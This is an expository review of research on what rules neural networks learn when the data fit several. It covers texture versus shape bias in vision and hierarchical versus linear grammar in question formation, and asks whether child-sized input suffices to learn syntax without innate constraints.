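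Networks showed the same pattern. After practice on the one-feature rule, their internal representations had an effective dimension of 1.09, compared with 2.93 after practice on the combined rule. When the researchers froze the internal layer so that only the output weights could change, the curriculum helped both groups of networks equally. This supports the explanation for networks, but for people the researchers had to infer the neglected features from choices and reaction times.

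The task has only eight possible inputs, so these effects may differ in size on large image collections. But the experiment shows that a few counterexamples in the training data may not be enough to make a learner give up a simple rule, even when a better rule is easy to state. The successful curriculum also required someone to know which bugs were the exceptions.

### Texture and shape in photographs

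The best-known shortcut in computer vision is classifying objects by texture instead of shape. Robert Geirhos, Matthias Bethge and their colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as the silhouette of a cat filled with elephant skin. According to Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019), people almost always named the shape, while four image classifiers tended to name the texture. In a similar test, *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018) reports that the convolutional network VGG-19 ranked the shape's label first for only 5 of 40 silhouettes. The network used shape more for artefacts than for animals.

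Much newer networks still differ from people. In September 2026, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University published a study in *iScience* comparing people with more than 200 networks. The networks varied widely in design and training, according to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026). The researchers altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes, others showed only a texture, such as fur, and others were filled with many small copies of objects, which kept the objects' details but destroyed the overall outline.

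No network matched the human pattern across all the conditions. When only the overall silhouette could identify the object, every network did worse than people. The cat with elephant skin offers two cues, and a network that chooses texture might still be able to recognise a cat from its outline. But a black silhouette has no informative texture, so poor performance on it suggests that the network learned too little about outlines. Shah and colleagues found an extreme case of this, in which their networks ignored every complex feature.

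*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) points out that, in addition to outlines, shading and internal contours convey shape, especially from unusual viewpoints. To study these cues, the researchers made 120,000 images of objects with substituted textures. They, too, describe networks as more biased towards texture than people are.

Texture is plausibly easier for a network to use than shape, for the same reason that colour is. But a preference for texture does not by itself measure how easy texture is to use. To apply the cost equation, someone would have to train the same network on textures alone and on outlines alone and compare how quickly it learned each.

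Texture is also not a shortcut in every task. A system that sorts fabrics should use it. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) argues that robust vision needs both local texture and overall shape, rather than a choice between them. The study scores networks on how well they recognise objects from the arrangement of their parts. Networks with higher scores also coped better with noise and relied more on the object than on the background.

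### Can diverse data make the intended rule the cheapest?

Defenders of general-purpose learning can reply, as they do about the red square, that a broad enough collection would include cases that expose the shortcut, such as water birds on land. The cost equation supports this reply up to a point. In the invented bird example, suppose more varied backgrounds raise the shortcut's excess from 0.30 to 0.95 bits per label. The robust rule then becomes the one with the fewest total bits after 500 examples instead of 1,800.

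The gain comes from variety, because adding photographs with the usual backgrounds leaves the cost per label at 0.30. Designers who know about a shortcut can collect cases that break it, but otherwise they have to hope that a broad collection includes such cases often enough. The *iScience* result suggests that current training methods have not yet done this for outlines.

Networks can still learn an environment-specific rule from varied data. In the second digit scenario, the two environments were balanced and colour alone predicted nothing, yet networks with enough data learned to identify the environment from the watermark. The result depends on the number of examples per environment. Suppose the environment-specific rule needs 3,000 bits for each collection of photographs it covers. With 500,000 photographs from a single collection, it needs 3,000 bits and the robust rule needs 25,500.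 If the same number of photographs came from ten collections, the environment-specific rule would need 30,000 bits and the robust rule would need fewer. A designer who wants the robust rule should therefore spend a fixed budget on photographing more places rather than taking more photographs of each place.

Accurate labels help for a different reason. In the second scenario, networks abandoned the digit's shape because another rule could predict the 15% of labels that were wrong. If the robust rule predicted every training label perfectly, a preference for simplicity would not favour a longer rule, however much data there was. Real labels contain mistakes, some of them systematic. If the people who label one collection tend to make a particular error, a rule that recognises the collection can reproduce it.

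Training on other tasks can also make the intended rule simpler to state. *Efficient task generalization and humanlike face perception* (Lee, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks trained to identify people from photographs barely generalised to a task that depended only on the geometry of faces. Networks trained on faces without texture did generalise to textured ones. Networks trained on ordinary coloured and textured faces to recognise emotions as well as identities relied less on texture and generalised well across the tasks. A likely explanation is that recognising emotions requires the network to learn facial geometry, so using it for identity too adds little complexity.

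Marty and colleagues suggest something similar about pretraining, in which a network learns from a large and varied collection before it starts the task. If pretraining shortened the robust bird rule from 500 bits to 100, the network would switch to it after only 200 examples. But pretraining can shorten other complex rules too. If it also shortened the environment-specific rule from 3,000 bits to 600, the network would switch away from the robust rule after 10,000 examples instead of 50,000. Pretraining favours the intended rule only if it helps the network learn that rule's features more than it helps the network recognise where each picture came from.

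## Do networks choose grammatical rules over word-order rules when the data fit both?

Grammar allows a cleaner test than photographs do, because researchers can state both the intended rule and its rival exactly and then generate training sentences that fit both. In the usual test, a network has to turn English statements into questions.

### The walrus test

"My walrus does move" becomes a question when the auxiliary verb "does" moves to the front. "My walrus who doesn't sing does move" has two auxiliaries, so a speaker has to choose which one to move. The hierarchical rule fronts the auxiliary of the main clause, which gives "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?" The linear rule fronts whichever auxiliary comes first, which gives "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?" English speakers follow the hierarchical rule. Noam Chomsky argued that children must have an innate preference for hierarchical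 rules.

*Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2018) introduced the version of the test that most later studies use. A small artificial grammar generates statements, and a marker after each one indicates whether the network must copy it or turn it into a question. In the training questions, the subject never has a relative clause such as "who doesn't sing", so the main auxiliary is always the first one and both rules give the right answer. Subjects with relative clauses appear in training only in statements the network has to copy. Without these statements, the training data would also fit a grammar in which subjects never have relative clauses.

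The held-out questions all have a relative clause on the subject. Most studies score only the first word of the network's output, because networks often garble the rest and the first word is enough to show which auxiliary the network moved. A network that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100%, and one that follows the linear rule scores 0%.

In a companion task, tense reinflection, the network changes a sentence from the past tense to the present. In "My zebra by the yaks swam", the verb should become "swims", because the subject is "zebra". A network that matches each verb to the most recent noun will produce "swim". In the training sentences the two nouns are both singular or both plural, so either rule gives the correct verb.

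### Results that seemed to conflict

McCoy, Frank and Linzen trained 1,200 recurrent networks in 2018, using six designs, two versions of the language and 100 random starting points for each combination. Only one design, a gated recurrent unit (GRU) with attention, strongly preferred fronting the main auxiliary. All six did so more often when the auxiliaries had to agree with their subjects, like "do" and "does", than when they never changed form, like "can", and agreement is an extra cue to phrase structure. But the GRU with attention got only about 3% of the held-out questions entirely right. In 24% of its outputs, it fronted the main auxiliary and deleted the other one, as in "could his newt who giggle could swim", a pattern neither rule produces.

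In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020), the same researchers tested whether such preferences carry over from one task to another. A GRU with one type of attention fronted the main auxiliary in 78% of held-out questions. On tense reinflection, however, every network that read sentences word by word made the verb agree with the most recent noun, and none got more than 5% of the main verbs right. Only a network built to follow each sentence's correct parse tree, the diagram of how its words group into phrases, did well on both tasks, scoring 99% on questions and 94% on verbs. The same network with incorrect trees scored 5% and 7%, and a word-by-word network given the correct phrases as brackets in the text scored 35% and 0%. The tree network could still learn the linear rule when the data required it, so the trees made it favour the grammatical rule without restricting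 it to that rule. McCoy and colleagues concluded that human-like generalisation may require syntactic structure in the architecture, at least for a system that learns from text alone.

Transformers did even worse at first. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (Petty and Frank, 2021) found that transformers fronted the main auxiliary in a median of 0.03% of held-out questions, with almost no variation across ten runs. The models also followed word-order rules in tense reinflection, in placing "not", and in interpreting "himself".

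Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, reported nearly the opposite. They kept training long after their transformers had mastered the familiar sentence types. Average accuracy on held-out questions was below 40% when earlier studies would have stopped, but later rose to somewhat below 90%. They called this structural grokking, after a similar delay in arithmetic tasks. Most runs succeeded with an intermediate number of layers, while few did with very few or very many. Murty and colleagues therefore attributed the earlier failures to stopping too early and to networks that were too shallow or too deep.

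### What the network has to predict

In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) noticed that Petty and Frank had also trained their transformers on a different task from Murty and colleagues. Petty and Frank's transformers learned only to produce the output sentence from the input. Murty and colleagues trained language models, which learn to predict every word, including those of the input. For "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" and its question, a language model's training error counts 21 predictions, including punctuation and the marker, while Petty and Frank's method counts only the ten in the question.

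To find out whether this mattered, the researchers compared five training objectives.

| Objective | What the network learns to predict |
|---|---|
| Language modelling | Every word of the input and output, from the words before it |
| Sequence-to-sequence | The output only, with separate parts for reading and writing |
| Prefix language modelling | The output only, with one part that does both |
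| Classification | A single answer, such as the auxiliary to front |
| Cloze completion | Words missing from the output, such as its auxiliaries |

The researchers also used five tasks: forming English questions, forming German questions, tense reinflection, turning active sentences into passive ones, and simple agreement, in which the network completes "my zebra by the yaks" with the right verb form. For each task, they trained networks on every suitable objective using five random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the examples.

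Nearly all the networks were close to perfect on familiar sentence types, but only language modelling led to hierarchical generalisation on all five tasks. It averaged about 75% on English questions and on tense reinflection, and on every task some seeds reached 100%. With the other objectives, none of the five seeds was perfect, except that prefix language modelling did well on passives and sequence-to-sequence training did well on tense reinflection. The sequence-to-sequence network may not have learned the hierarchical rule, because the first noun in the tense reinflection sentences is always the subject, so matching the verb to the first noun also works. Ahuja and colleagues also found little tree-like structure inside that network.

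The networks trained for equally long under every objective, so early stopping can't explain these failures. Depth alone can't explain them either. On English questions, the researchers tried 2 to 16 layers for the other objectives, and none matched language modelling. The closest was a 12-layer prefix language model, which averaged 60% and was perfect on three of five seeds. The effect also isn't specific to transformers. A GRU learned the hierarchical rule for questions when trained as a language model, but not with sequence-to-sequence training.

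This weakens the 2020 conclusion that the architecture must contain syntactic structure. Language modelling contains no information about clauses or auxiliaries, so it builds in much less structure than a parse tree does.

Scores based on the first word still overstate how well the networks follow the hierarchical rule. DuSell and Cotterell (2025) also scored whole questions in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*. Their ordinary transformer, a small language model, usually fronted the main auxiliary, but its complete questions matched the linear rule more often than the hierarchical one. They then replaced one attention layer with a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first, which suits clauses nested inside other clauses. The network received no parse trees and had to learn how to use the stack. On average it gave the entirely correct question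 a probability of 32%, compared with typically 0% for earlier networks without parse trees. On tense reinflection, it still favoured agreement with the most recent noun. A stack therefore adds useful structure without supplying parse trees, but it is not a general solution.

### Both rules in one network

A network's score on held-out questions may not show what it has learned. Ahuja and colleagues examined a transformer partway through training, when it scored 30%. It had 48 attention heads, the components that gather information from other words. The researchers switched off some heads, without changing any weights, to search for subsets that would work alone.

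Choosing heads using 100 examples of the held-out type left a subnetwork that scored 100% on held-out questions. Choosing heads that did well on the training data but badly on those examples left one that scored 0% on held-out questions, as the linear rule would, and still handled familiar sentences perfectly. The same search failed on networks with random weights, so the search had not created the rules.

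The linear subnetwork became detectable after about 6,000 training steps and the hierarchical one after about 9,000, when the full network still scored only 5%. Both then persisted for most of training, even as the full network moved towards the hierarchical rule. So for much of the delay that Murty and colleagues observed, the network already contains a usable version of the hierarchical rule, but that version has little influence on the output.

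When the researchers added 10,000 questions that fit only the hierarchical rule to the original 100,000 examples, the full network generalised perfectly within a few thousand steps, and searches with 128 settings found no linear subnetwork. With 10,000 examples that fit only the linear rule instead, they found no subnetwork that followed the hierarchical rule and also handled familiar sentences. The two rules seem to coexist because the original data fit both.

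The search found neither rule in networks with one attention head per layer, although the full networks averaged about 70% on held-out questions.

### Why a hierarchical grammar can be simpler

The linear rule looks simpler for a network that only has to name the auxiliary, because the rule does not involve phrases. A language model has to predict whole sentences, so Ahuja and colleagues compared whole grammars.

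They represented word-order rules with a regular grammar, which builds a sentence from left to right. Each of its rules adds one word and determines which rules can add the next. If a relative clause such as "who sings" can follow both a subject and an object, the grammar needs two sets of rules for it, one that leads to the main verb and one that leads to the end of the sentence. They represented the hierarchical rule with a context-free grammar, which builds phrases inside phrases. It can describe a relative clause once and use the description in both places.

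The hierarchical grammar becomes more compact relative to the linear one as the language becomes more varied. The researchers wrote both kinds of grammar for the simple agreement task, using categories such as "singular noun" in place of words. The hierarchical grammar needed 21 rules to generate 18 types of sentence, and the linear one needed 22. For 180 types, including sentences with relative clauses, the hierarchical grammar needed 38 rules and the linear one 63.

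The comparison then uses Bayes' rule, as Mingard and colleagues did, but with grammars in place of functions. The posterior probability of a grammar G is proportional to its prior p(G) times its likelihood p(D | G), where D is the data. The prior is higher for simpler grammars. It halves with each additional phrase symbol and each additional rule for expanding a symbol, and falls further with each choice about what a rule contains. The likelihood is the probability that the grammar generates exactly the sentence types in the data. A grammar that also generates many other types spreads its probability over them, so its likelihood is lower. The negative logarithms of the prior and likelihood are the two parts of a description length, as in the MDL principle.

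The two large grammars each generate 180 types, and the 120 they share formed the training data. The researchers also included a one-state grammar, which lets any category follow any other, and a grammar that simply lists the observed types. The list gives each type a probability of 1/120, so its log likelihood is 120 × ln(1/120), or about −574. A log likelihood closer to zero means a better fit.

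| Grammar | 120 types: prior | Likelihood | Total | 12 types: prior | Likelihood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −169 | −34 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −190 | −30 | −220 |
| List of observed types | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −281 | −30 | −311 |
| One-state | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −51 | −121 | −172 |

On the 120 sentence types, the hierarchical grammar fits slightly worse than the linear one, by 23 nats, but its prior is better by 252 nats. Its net advantage is 229 nats, or about 330 bits. Transformers trained on 50,000 sentences of these types chose the hierarchically correct main verb in nearly 100% of held-out sentences.

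The 12 sentence types are those common to the two small grammars. For these types, the one-state grammar, a very simple regular grammar, has the best total. Transformers trained on 50,000 sentences of these types got about 50% of the main verbs right, and so showed no preference between the two rules. Ahuja and colleagues offer this case as a check on their account, because the networks do not follow the hierarchical grammar when it is no longer the best explanation of the data.

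The researchers varied the strength of the prior and got the same rankings. They also used an automatic search to shorten their handwritten grammars. This reduced the hierarchical grammar's advantage over the linear one from 229 to 67 on the 120 types, so much of the original gap came from how they had written the linear grammar.

### Which training sentences decide the outcome?

*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* also reports that removing the copying examples sharply reduced accuracy on held-out English questions. To find out which of those examples matter, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, varied the mix of centre-embedded sentences, in which a clause separates the subject from its verb ("my unicorn who doesn't sing does move"), and right-branching ones, in which any clause comes at the end. They kept the questions in the training data the same and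 trained language models from 50 random seeds on each mixture.

| Statements to copy | Result on held-out questions |
|---|---|
| None | No seed learned the hierarchical rule |
| All right-branching | About 25%, the same as guessing among four auxiliaries |
| 99% right-branching, 1% centre-embedded | 0%, so the networks followed the linear rule |
| All centre-embedded | Strong preference for the hierarchical rule |

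The sentences that the network only had to copy thus determined how it formed questions. When just 1% of the sentences in an otherwise centre-embedded set were right-branching, the network was noticeably less likely to adopt the hierarchical rule.

With mixed data, the outcome depended on the random seed. Some runs settled on the hierarchical rule and scored 100%, others settled on the linear rule and scored 0%, and many kept switching between the two while their accuracy on familiar sentences stayed perfect. An average such as 75% can therefore combine scores from networks that behave quite differently.

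The variety of tree shapes in the centre-embedded statements also affected what networks learned. With fewer than five shapes, networks memorised them and did not extend the rule to unfamiliar ones. Training was unstable with 5 to 20 shapes, and with 50 or more, networks reliably learned the hierarchical rule. This fits the simplicity account, since a list of shapes is short when there are few of them but becomes longer than a general grammar when there are many.

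Models trained on natural text still depend on evidence that distinguishes the two kinds of rule. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) removed deeply nested sentences from Wikipedia articles, along with sentences in which another noun phrase comes between subject and verb. After two stages of training on this filtered English text, a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 preferred the correct verb form in 56% of test pairs (guessing would give 50%). When the removed kinds of sentence made up half of the first-stage data, the figure rose only to 61%. Similar evidence from German, Russian or Japanese in the first stage added less than two percentage points.

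### Is simplicity the cause?

Ahuja and colleagues describe their result as a correlation between what an ideal Bayesian learner would choose and what transformers do. They do not claim that transformers contain these grammars. The evidence comes from two datasets and one task, because tasks that involve pairs of sentences, such as question formation, would need a more complicated kind of grammar.

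The smaller dataset supports the account less than it first appears to. The hierarchical grammar still beats the linear one by 17, yet the networks showed no preference between the two rules. The explanation has to be that the one-state grammar beats both. But that grammar would also permit a string of four verbs, so scoring 50% on verb forms is weak evidence that the networks had learned anything like it. Depth also changed the result, although each grammar's posterior depends only on the data and the prior. Transformers with only two layers followed the linear rule on the same 12 types.

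It is also unclear how to count the data. The calculation counts each sentence type once, however often it occurs. If the 50,000 training sentences were spread evenly over the 120 types and each counted separately, every likelihood in the table would be about 417 times as large. The totals would be roughly −244,000 for the list, −257,000 for the linear grammar and −267,000 for the hierarchical grammar, so an ideal learner would memorise the list. Counting types avoids this but makes frequency irrelevant, whereas Qin and colleagues found that changing the proportion of centre-embedded sentences could reverse the outcome. Neither way of counting matches what the networks did.

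Qin and colleagues also object that the account does not explain why the hierarchical rule appears late or why different seeds lead to different rules. The posterior is the same for all 50 seeds. A defender could answer that the posterior describes where training tends to end up, not how it gets there, and that some runs get stuck, as the networks in the cartoon-bug experiment did. But then simplicity alone does not predict which rule a particular network will follow.

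There is good evidence that general-purpose networks can learn the hierarchical rule without built-in trees, and that varied, nested sentences help them do so. There is much weaker evidence that they learn it because the hierarchical grammar is simpler. Changing the training sentences alters the relative simplicity of the grammars, but also how often each rule is useful and how quickly a network can learn it. A more direct test would keep the sentences fixed and vary only the strength of the network's simplicity bias, as Mingard and colleagues did for small networks with yes-or-no outputs. If simplicity is the cause, weakening the bias should make the hierarchical rule less common on the 120 types.

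## Is child-sized input enough to learn grammar without innate constraints?

Most of the networks in the previous section learned from artificial sentences that researchers had designed to fit two rules at once, whereas children learn from the speech around them. Since the 1960s Noam Chomsky has argued that this speech is too sparse to single out the right grammar, so children must be born with constraints on which grammars they consider. Researchers can now test this poverty-of-the-stimulus argument by training networks on about as many words as a child hears.

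### The premises and their tests

For English questions, the argument has three premises:

1. Children reliably acquire the hierarchical rule, which fronts the auxiliary of the main clause.
2. They hear too few sentences that contradict the linear rule, which fronts whichever auxiliary comes first.
3. No general-purpose learner could get from the rest of what children hear to the hierarchical rule.

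The conclusion is that children have an innate bias, specific to language, towards hierarchical rules.

Studies of children test the first premise. Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023), in *How poor is the stimulus?*, report that children between three and five make many mistakes with questions such as "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?" Their usual mistake is to move the right auxiliary to the front but also leave it in its old position, as in "Did the dog who has seen a boy did try?" They rarely move the first auxiliary ("has" in this example) instead.

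Chomsky suggested that a person might "go through life without having heard any of the relevant examples". Counting the sentences children hear can test this claim. Julie Legate and Charles Yang estimated in 2002 that such examples make up less than 0.1% of the sentences people address to children, a figure that Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) cite in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*.

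The third premise is harder to test, and it includes a claim about simplicity. In *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier (2011) point out that a learner who knew nothing about human language might well find the linear rule simpler, because only the hierarchical rule assumes phrases, which the learner cannot observe. If so, a general preference for simplicity would lead children to the wrong rule.

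Computer models can support three claims about grammar. Grammar is learnable in principle if a learner without innate grammatical constraints can acquire it from text, however much that takes. It is learnable from a child's input if such a learner needs only the tens of millions of words that a child hears by age five. A model learns the way children do if it also goes through similar stages and makes similar mistakes. Only learnability from a child's input contradicts the third premise. Demonstrating it would remove a reason to believe in innate constraints, but children might still have them.

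### A learner that compares whole grammars

Perfors and colleagues challenged the third premise with an ideal learner that compares complete grammars instead of two rules for forming questions. The learner can represent hierarchical phrase-structure grammars as well as several alternatives, and it uses Bayes' rule to work out which grammar is most probable given a collection of speech to children. Ahuja and colleagues compared grammars in a similar way, as described in the previous section.

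Perfors and colleagues found that this learner could recognise hierarchical phrase structure from typical child-directed speech, without an innate preference for it. Sentences that show which rule forms questions may be rare or absent, but many other sentences provide evidence about whether the language has phrases. The grammar that best explains everything the child hears can therefore include a rule that looks more complicated by itself.

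The learner must be able to represent hierarchical grammars from the start, and a nativist could call this ability innate structure. Perfors and colleagues accept that it may be innate but deny that it is specific to language, since people also use hierarchies to think about families, organisations and plans. The study also leaves out some of the learning problem, because it describes what an ideal learner would conclude and uses data in which each word is replaced by its part of speech, as Yedetore and colleagues note.

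Chomsky and three colleagues objected in *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited* (Berwick, Pietroski and colleagues, 2011) that this approach does not explain the knowledge that matters. For example, English speakers know that "Can eagles that fly eat?" asks whether eagles that fly are able to eat. They also know that it cannot ask whether eagles that are able to fly eat, although that would be a sensible question. The restriction holds even when it produces nonsense. "Was the hiker who lost kept walking in circles?" cannot ask whether the hiker who was lost kept walking in circles, though people would expect that meaning.

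A child could therefore discover that sentences have phrases and still not know which meanings a question can have. Perfors and colleagues say they are not trying to explain how children learn the question rule itself. Their result weakens the case for innate knowledge that language is hierarchical, but it doesn't explain how children learn to pair questions with meanings. The network experiments that follow compare strings of words, so they don't explain this either.

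Berwick and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Fred Dyer and Jeffrey Dickinson let young bees forage only in the late afternoon. On their first overcast morning, the bees found food and directed others to it as if they knew where the sun was, though they had never seen it in the morning. Researchers can't restrict a child's experience of language in this way, but they can choose every sentence that a network receives.

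### Networks trained on speech to children

Yedetore and colleagues trained transformers and recurrent networks on transcripts from CHILDES, a collection of conversations with children. Removing the children's own speech left 9.6 million words, of which they used about 8.5 million for training. This is slightly less than the roughly 10 to 33 million words that American children hear by the age of three.

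The networks learned to predict the next word better than a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it. The researchers then took statements with two auxiliaries, such as "The dog who has seen a boy did try", and made six questions from each. Each question began with either the first auxiliary or the main one, and omitted the first, the main or neither from its original position. A network that had learned the hierarchical rule would give the highest probability to "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?"

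The correct form was the second-rarest choice. The networks most often chose "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which fronts the first auxiliary but deletes the main auxiliary. Even counting the form that children produce by mistake, with the main auxiliary in both places, the networks chose a fully hierarchical question only 26% to 27% of the time.

In a second experiment, networks learned to turn statements into questions using 10,870 pairs from the transcripts. They chose the first word of ordinary questions almost perfectly. When the two rules gave different first words, the networks followed the linear rule more often than the hierarchical one. With some pairs of auxiliaries they followed neither rule and nearly always put the same word first, wherever it stood in the statement. When the networks were trained on the whole collection beforehand, the recurrent networks did slightly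 better but the transformers did worse.

These results show that a learner can capture the statistics of child-directed speech well without learning the hierarchical rule. Yedetore and colleagues think this favours an innate hierarchical bias, though they acknowledge that some other general-purpose learner might succeed. Their networks also lacked intonation, meaning and the visible surroundings, any of which might help a child.

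In the previous section, transformers trained to predict every word often learned the hierarchical rule. The failure here may be due to differences in the training sentences. Qin and colleagues found that networks needed many sentences with a clause between the subject and its verb, and the sentences in this part of CHILDES average only five words.

### Four phenomena without direct evidence

In 2026 Yang and colleagues ran a broader test, POSH-BENCH, which covers four patterns that linguists have used to argue for innate constraints.

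| Phenomenon | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Question formation | Will the man who the boy did see leave? | Did the man who the boy see will leave? |
| Islands (phrases that a question word cannot come from) | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? | Who did he trust Jack after seeing? |
| Binding (what words like "herself" refer to) | The boy said the girl likes herself. | The boy said the girl likes himself. |
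| "Wanna" | When do you wanna laugh? | Who do you wanna laugh? |

The four phenomena divide into nine sentence types, with 500 pairs of each. A network gets a pair right if it predicts the acceptable sentence better than the unacceptable one, and guessing would score 50%. GPT-5.4, a large commercial model, scored above 90% on every type when asked which sentence was grammatical.

The researchers built collections of 10, 30 and 50 million words, because estimates of what children hear by the age of five range from about 6 to 60 million. About three-quarters of the text was transcribed speech, and the rest included simple stories and encyclopaedia articles. They then removed the direct evidence, meaning sentences that support the correct rule and contradict its rival. For question formation, they removed questions whose subject contains a relative clause, which were about 0.22% of sentences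 by a deliberately broad count. For binding, they removed sentences in which at least two nouns or pronouns came before a word like "herself", which were about 0.07%. They could identify no direct evidence to remove for islands or "wanna". They left a further collection of 100 million words, closer to a young adolescent's experience, unfiltered.

The table gives the average accuracy of three transformers at each size. The last column gives the accuracy of a 5-gram model trained on the filtered 10 million words.

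| Phenomenon | 10 million words | 30 million | 50 million | 100 million, unfiltered | 5-gram model, 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question formation | 55.7% | 54.7% | 53.8% | 51.9% | 60.7% |
| Islands | 68.2% | 72.0% | 72.2% | 81.5% | 58.3% |
| Binding | 52.8% | 57.6% | 65.1% | 73.1% | 45.3% |
| "Wanna" | 77.7% | 70.1% | 84.9% | 92.1% | 77.4% |

Yang and colleagues emphasise that transformers scored above chance on all four phenomena after training on only 10 million words that contained no direct evidence of them. They take this to challenge the view that only innate syntax could produce such generalisations.

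The 5-gram model's scores weaken the evidence from questions and "wanna". The model cannot relate an auxiliary to a main verb many words away, yet it did better than the transformers on questions and equally well on "wanna". The unacceptable questions contain unusual sequences such as "see will", so a model may reject many of them without any rule about clauses. The transformers' results on islands and binding are better evidence, because the transformers did clearly better than the 5-gram model on both.

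Averages also hide failures on particular types of sentence. In "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself", the last word has to match "dad", not "girl". After training on 10 million words, transformers got 44.6% of sentences like this right, significantly worse than guessing, and after 100 million they got 55.1%. On the easier binding sentences, like the one in the table of examples, their accuracy rose from 61.0% to 91.1%.

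Restoring the direct evidence at its natural rate barely changed scores on questions: with 10 million words, transformers scored 55.0% with the evidence and 55.7% without it. Changing the source of the text had a larger effect. Transformers trained on Wikipedia scored between 58.7% and 61.0% on questions, but only 25.6% on "wanna" after 10 million words, probably because the word is very rare in written text.

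Children improve much faster. Yang and colleagues collected these results from earlier studies.

| Phenomenon | Younger children | Older children |
|---|---|---|
| Question formation | 38% (3 years 2 months to 4 years 7 months) | 80% (4 years 7 months to 5 years 11 months) |
| Islands: "after seeing Jack" type | 67% (age 3) | 78% (age 4) |
| Islands: relative-clause type | 55.3% (ages 3 to 4) | 92.5% (ages 4 to 5) |
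| Binding | 57.5% (4 to 4½) | 89.4% (6 to 6½) |

The children had to produce sentences or act them out, so their percentages are not directly comparable with the networks'. For example, a child who scores 38% when producing questions is not doing worse than chance. But the rates of improvement differ greatly. Children's accuracy on questions doubles within about two years, while the transformers' accuracy did not rise with ten times as many words. On binding, children are close to 90% by age six, while the transformers were still below 75% after 100 million words.

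More text eventually helps. GPT-2, which has the same architecture as the larger transformers in the study but was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, scored 78.7% on questions. Together with GPT-5.4's scores, this is good evidence that the question rule is learnable in principle, but POSH-BENCH provides little evidence that standard networks can learn it from a child's input.

### Adding biases to the network

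If general-purpose networks learn less efficiently than children, an obvious next step is to give them some of the biases children may have. Yang and colleagues tried three such biases in a small transformer trained on 10 million words.

One group of networks was first trained on strings of matching brackets of several kinds. Each opening bracket needs a closing one later in the string, just as a subject needs a verb that may come much later. The strings give a network some practice with long-distance structure but contain no information about English. A later section covers other work on transferring biases through earlier training.

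Another group received much stronger guidance. A parser, a program that analyses grammar, identified which words in each training sentence depend on which others. Training then encouraged the network's attention to follow distances in the resulting tree, so a subject and its verb counted as close even with a long clause between them.

The remaining bias imitates a young child's limited memory. In 1990 the psychologist Elissa Newport proposed that a limited memory may help children by making them concentrate on short stretches of speech. The researchers lowered the attention score of each earlier word in proportion to its distance from the current word, and multiplied this penalty by 0.6 after each pass through the data. After ten passes the penalty was 0.6% of its original size, and the network could use distant words freely.

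Tree guidance produced the best results on three general tests of grammar, and the memory limit produced the second best. On POSH-BENCH the differences were smaller and less consistent, and no bias reliably improved results on all four phenomena. Tree guidance helped with questions and binding but not islands, while brackets combined with the memory limit helped with islands.

This is awkward for empiricists because ordinary networks are already very good at finding statistical patterns in text, yet still need far more of it than children do. Nativists also have a difficulty, because the tree-guided network was given a grammatical analysis of every training sentence. That is more help than they usually suppose a child has, since a child with an innate preference for trees must still work out each sentence's structure. If the lack of a hierarchical bias were the main reason for the networks'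 inefficiency, tree guidance should have made a large and general difference.

A nativist can reply that these trees show which words depend on each other but do not include the constraints on questions and islands, which may be what is innate. Yang and colleagues tested only one version of each bias, with fixed settings and the smallest collection, so another version might work better. An empiricist can reply that the missing ingredient is meaning or social interaction, since the networks had only text. Sight is unlikely to be essential, because blind children also learn language.

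### Patterns that even large models miss

Ethan Wilcox, Richard Futrell and Roger Levy found that networks learn many restrictions on questions, including islands, and concluded that these need not be innate. Lan, Chemla and Katzir responded in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, defending Chomsky's argument using rarer constructions.

The sentence "I know who you talked with yesterday" has a gap after "with", where the person's name would normally go. English does not usually allow a gap inside a subject, so "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon" is unacceptable. But it becomes acceptable with a second gap, as in "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon", where the person John is talking to is also the person who will be annoyed. Linguists call the gap inside the subject a parasitic gap, because it depends on the other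 one. Similarly, in "I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon", each of the two parts joined by "and" needs a gap.

The researchers tested seven models on thousands of such sentences. After "is going to annoy", a model should find "soon" more probable than "you". Its preference is

Δ = log₂ P(soon) − log₂ P(you),

and it succeeds if Δ is positive. GPT-3 succeeded on 40.9% of the sentences with parasitic gaps, and no other model exceeded 18.1%.

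A model might have learned the pattern but fail the test because "you" is a common word. Lan and colleagues therefore also compared Δ after "who" with Δ in a matching sentence with "that", which should not have a gap. If "soon" has a probability of 1% and "you" 4% after "who", Δ is −2. If Δ is −6 after "that", the model fails the original test but passes the comparison, because "who" has made a gap more likely. Only the two models with the most training data did convincingly well on this easier measure. GPT-3's training text was equivalent to about 10,000 years of a child's experience.

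To test whether the networks failed only because they are poor learners, Lan and colleagues added a few hundred sentences with the required gaps to a transformer's Wikipedia training text and retrained it. On the easier measure, its score rose from 14.4% to 65.5% for parasitic gaps and from 56.7% to 97.2% for the sentences joined by "and". They tentatively infer that the original text contained too little evidence and that a neutral learner would also fail.

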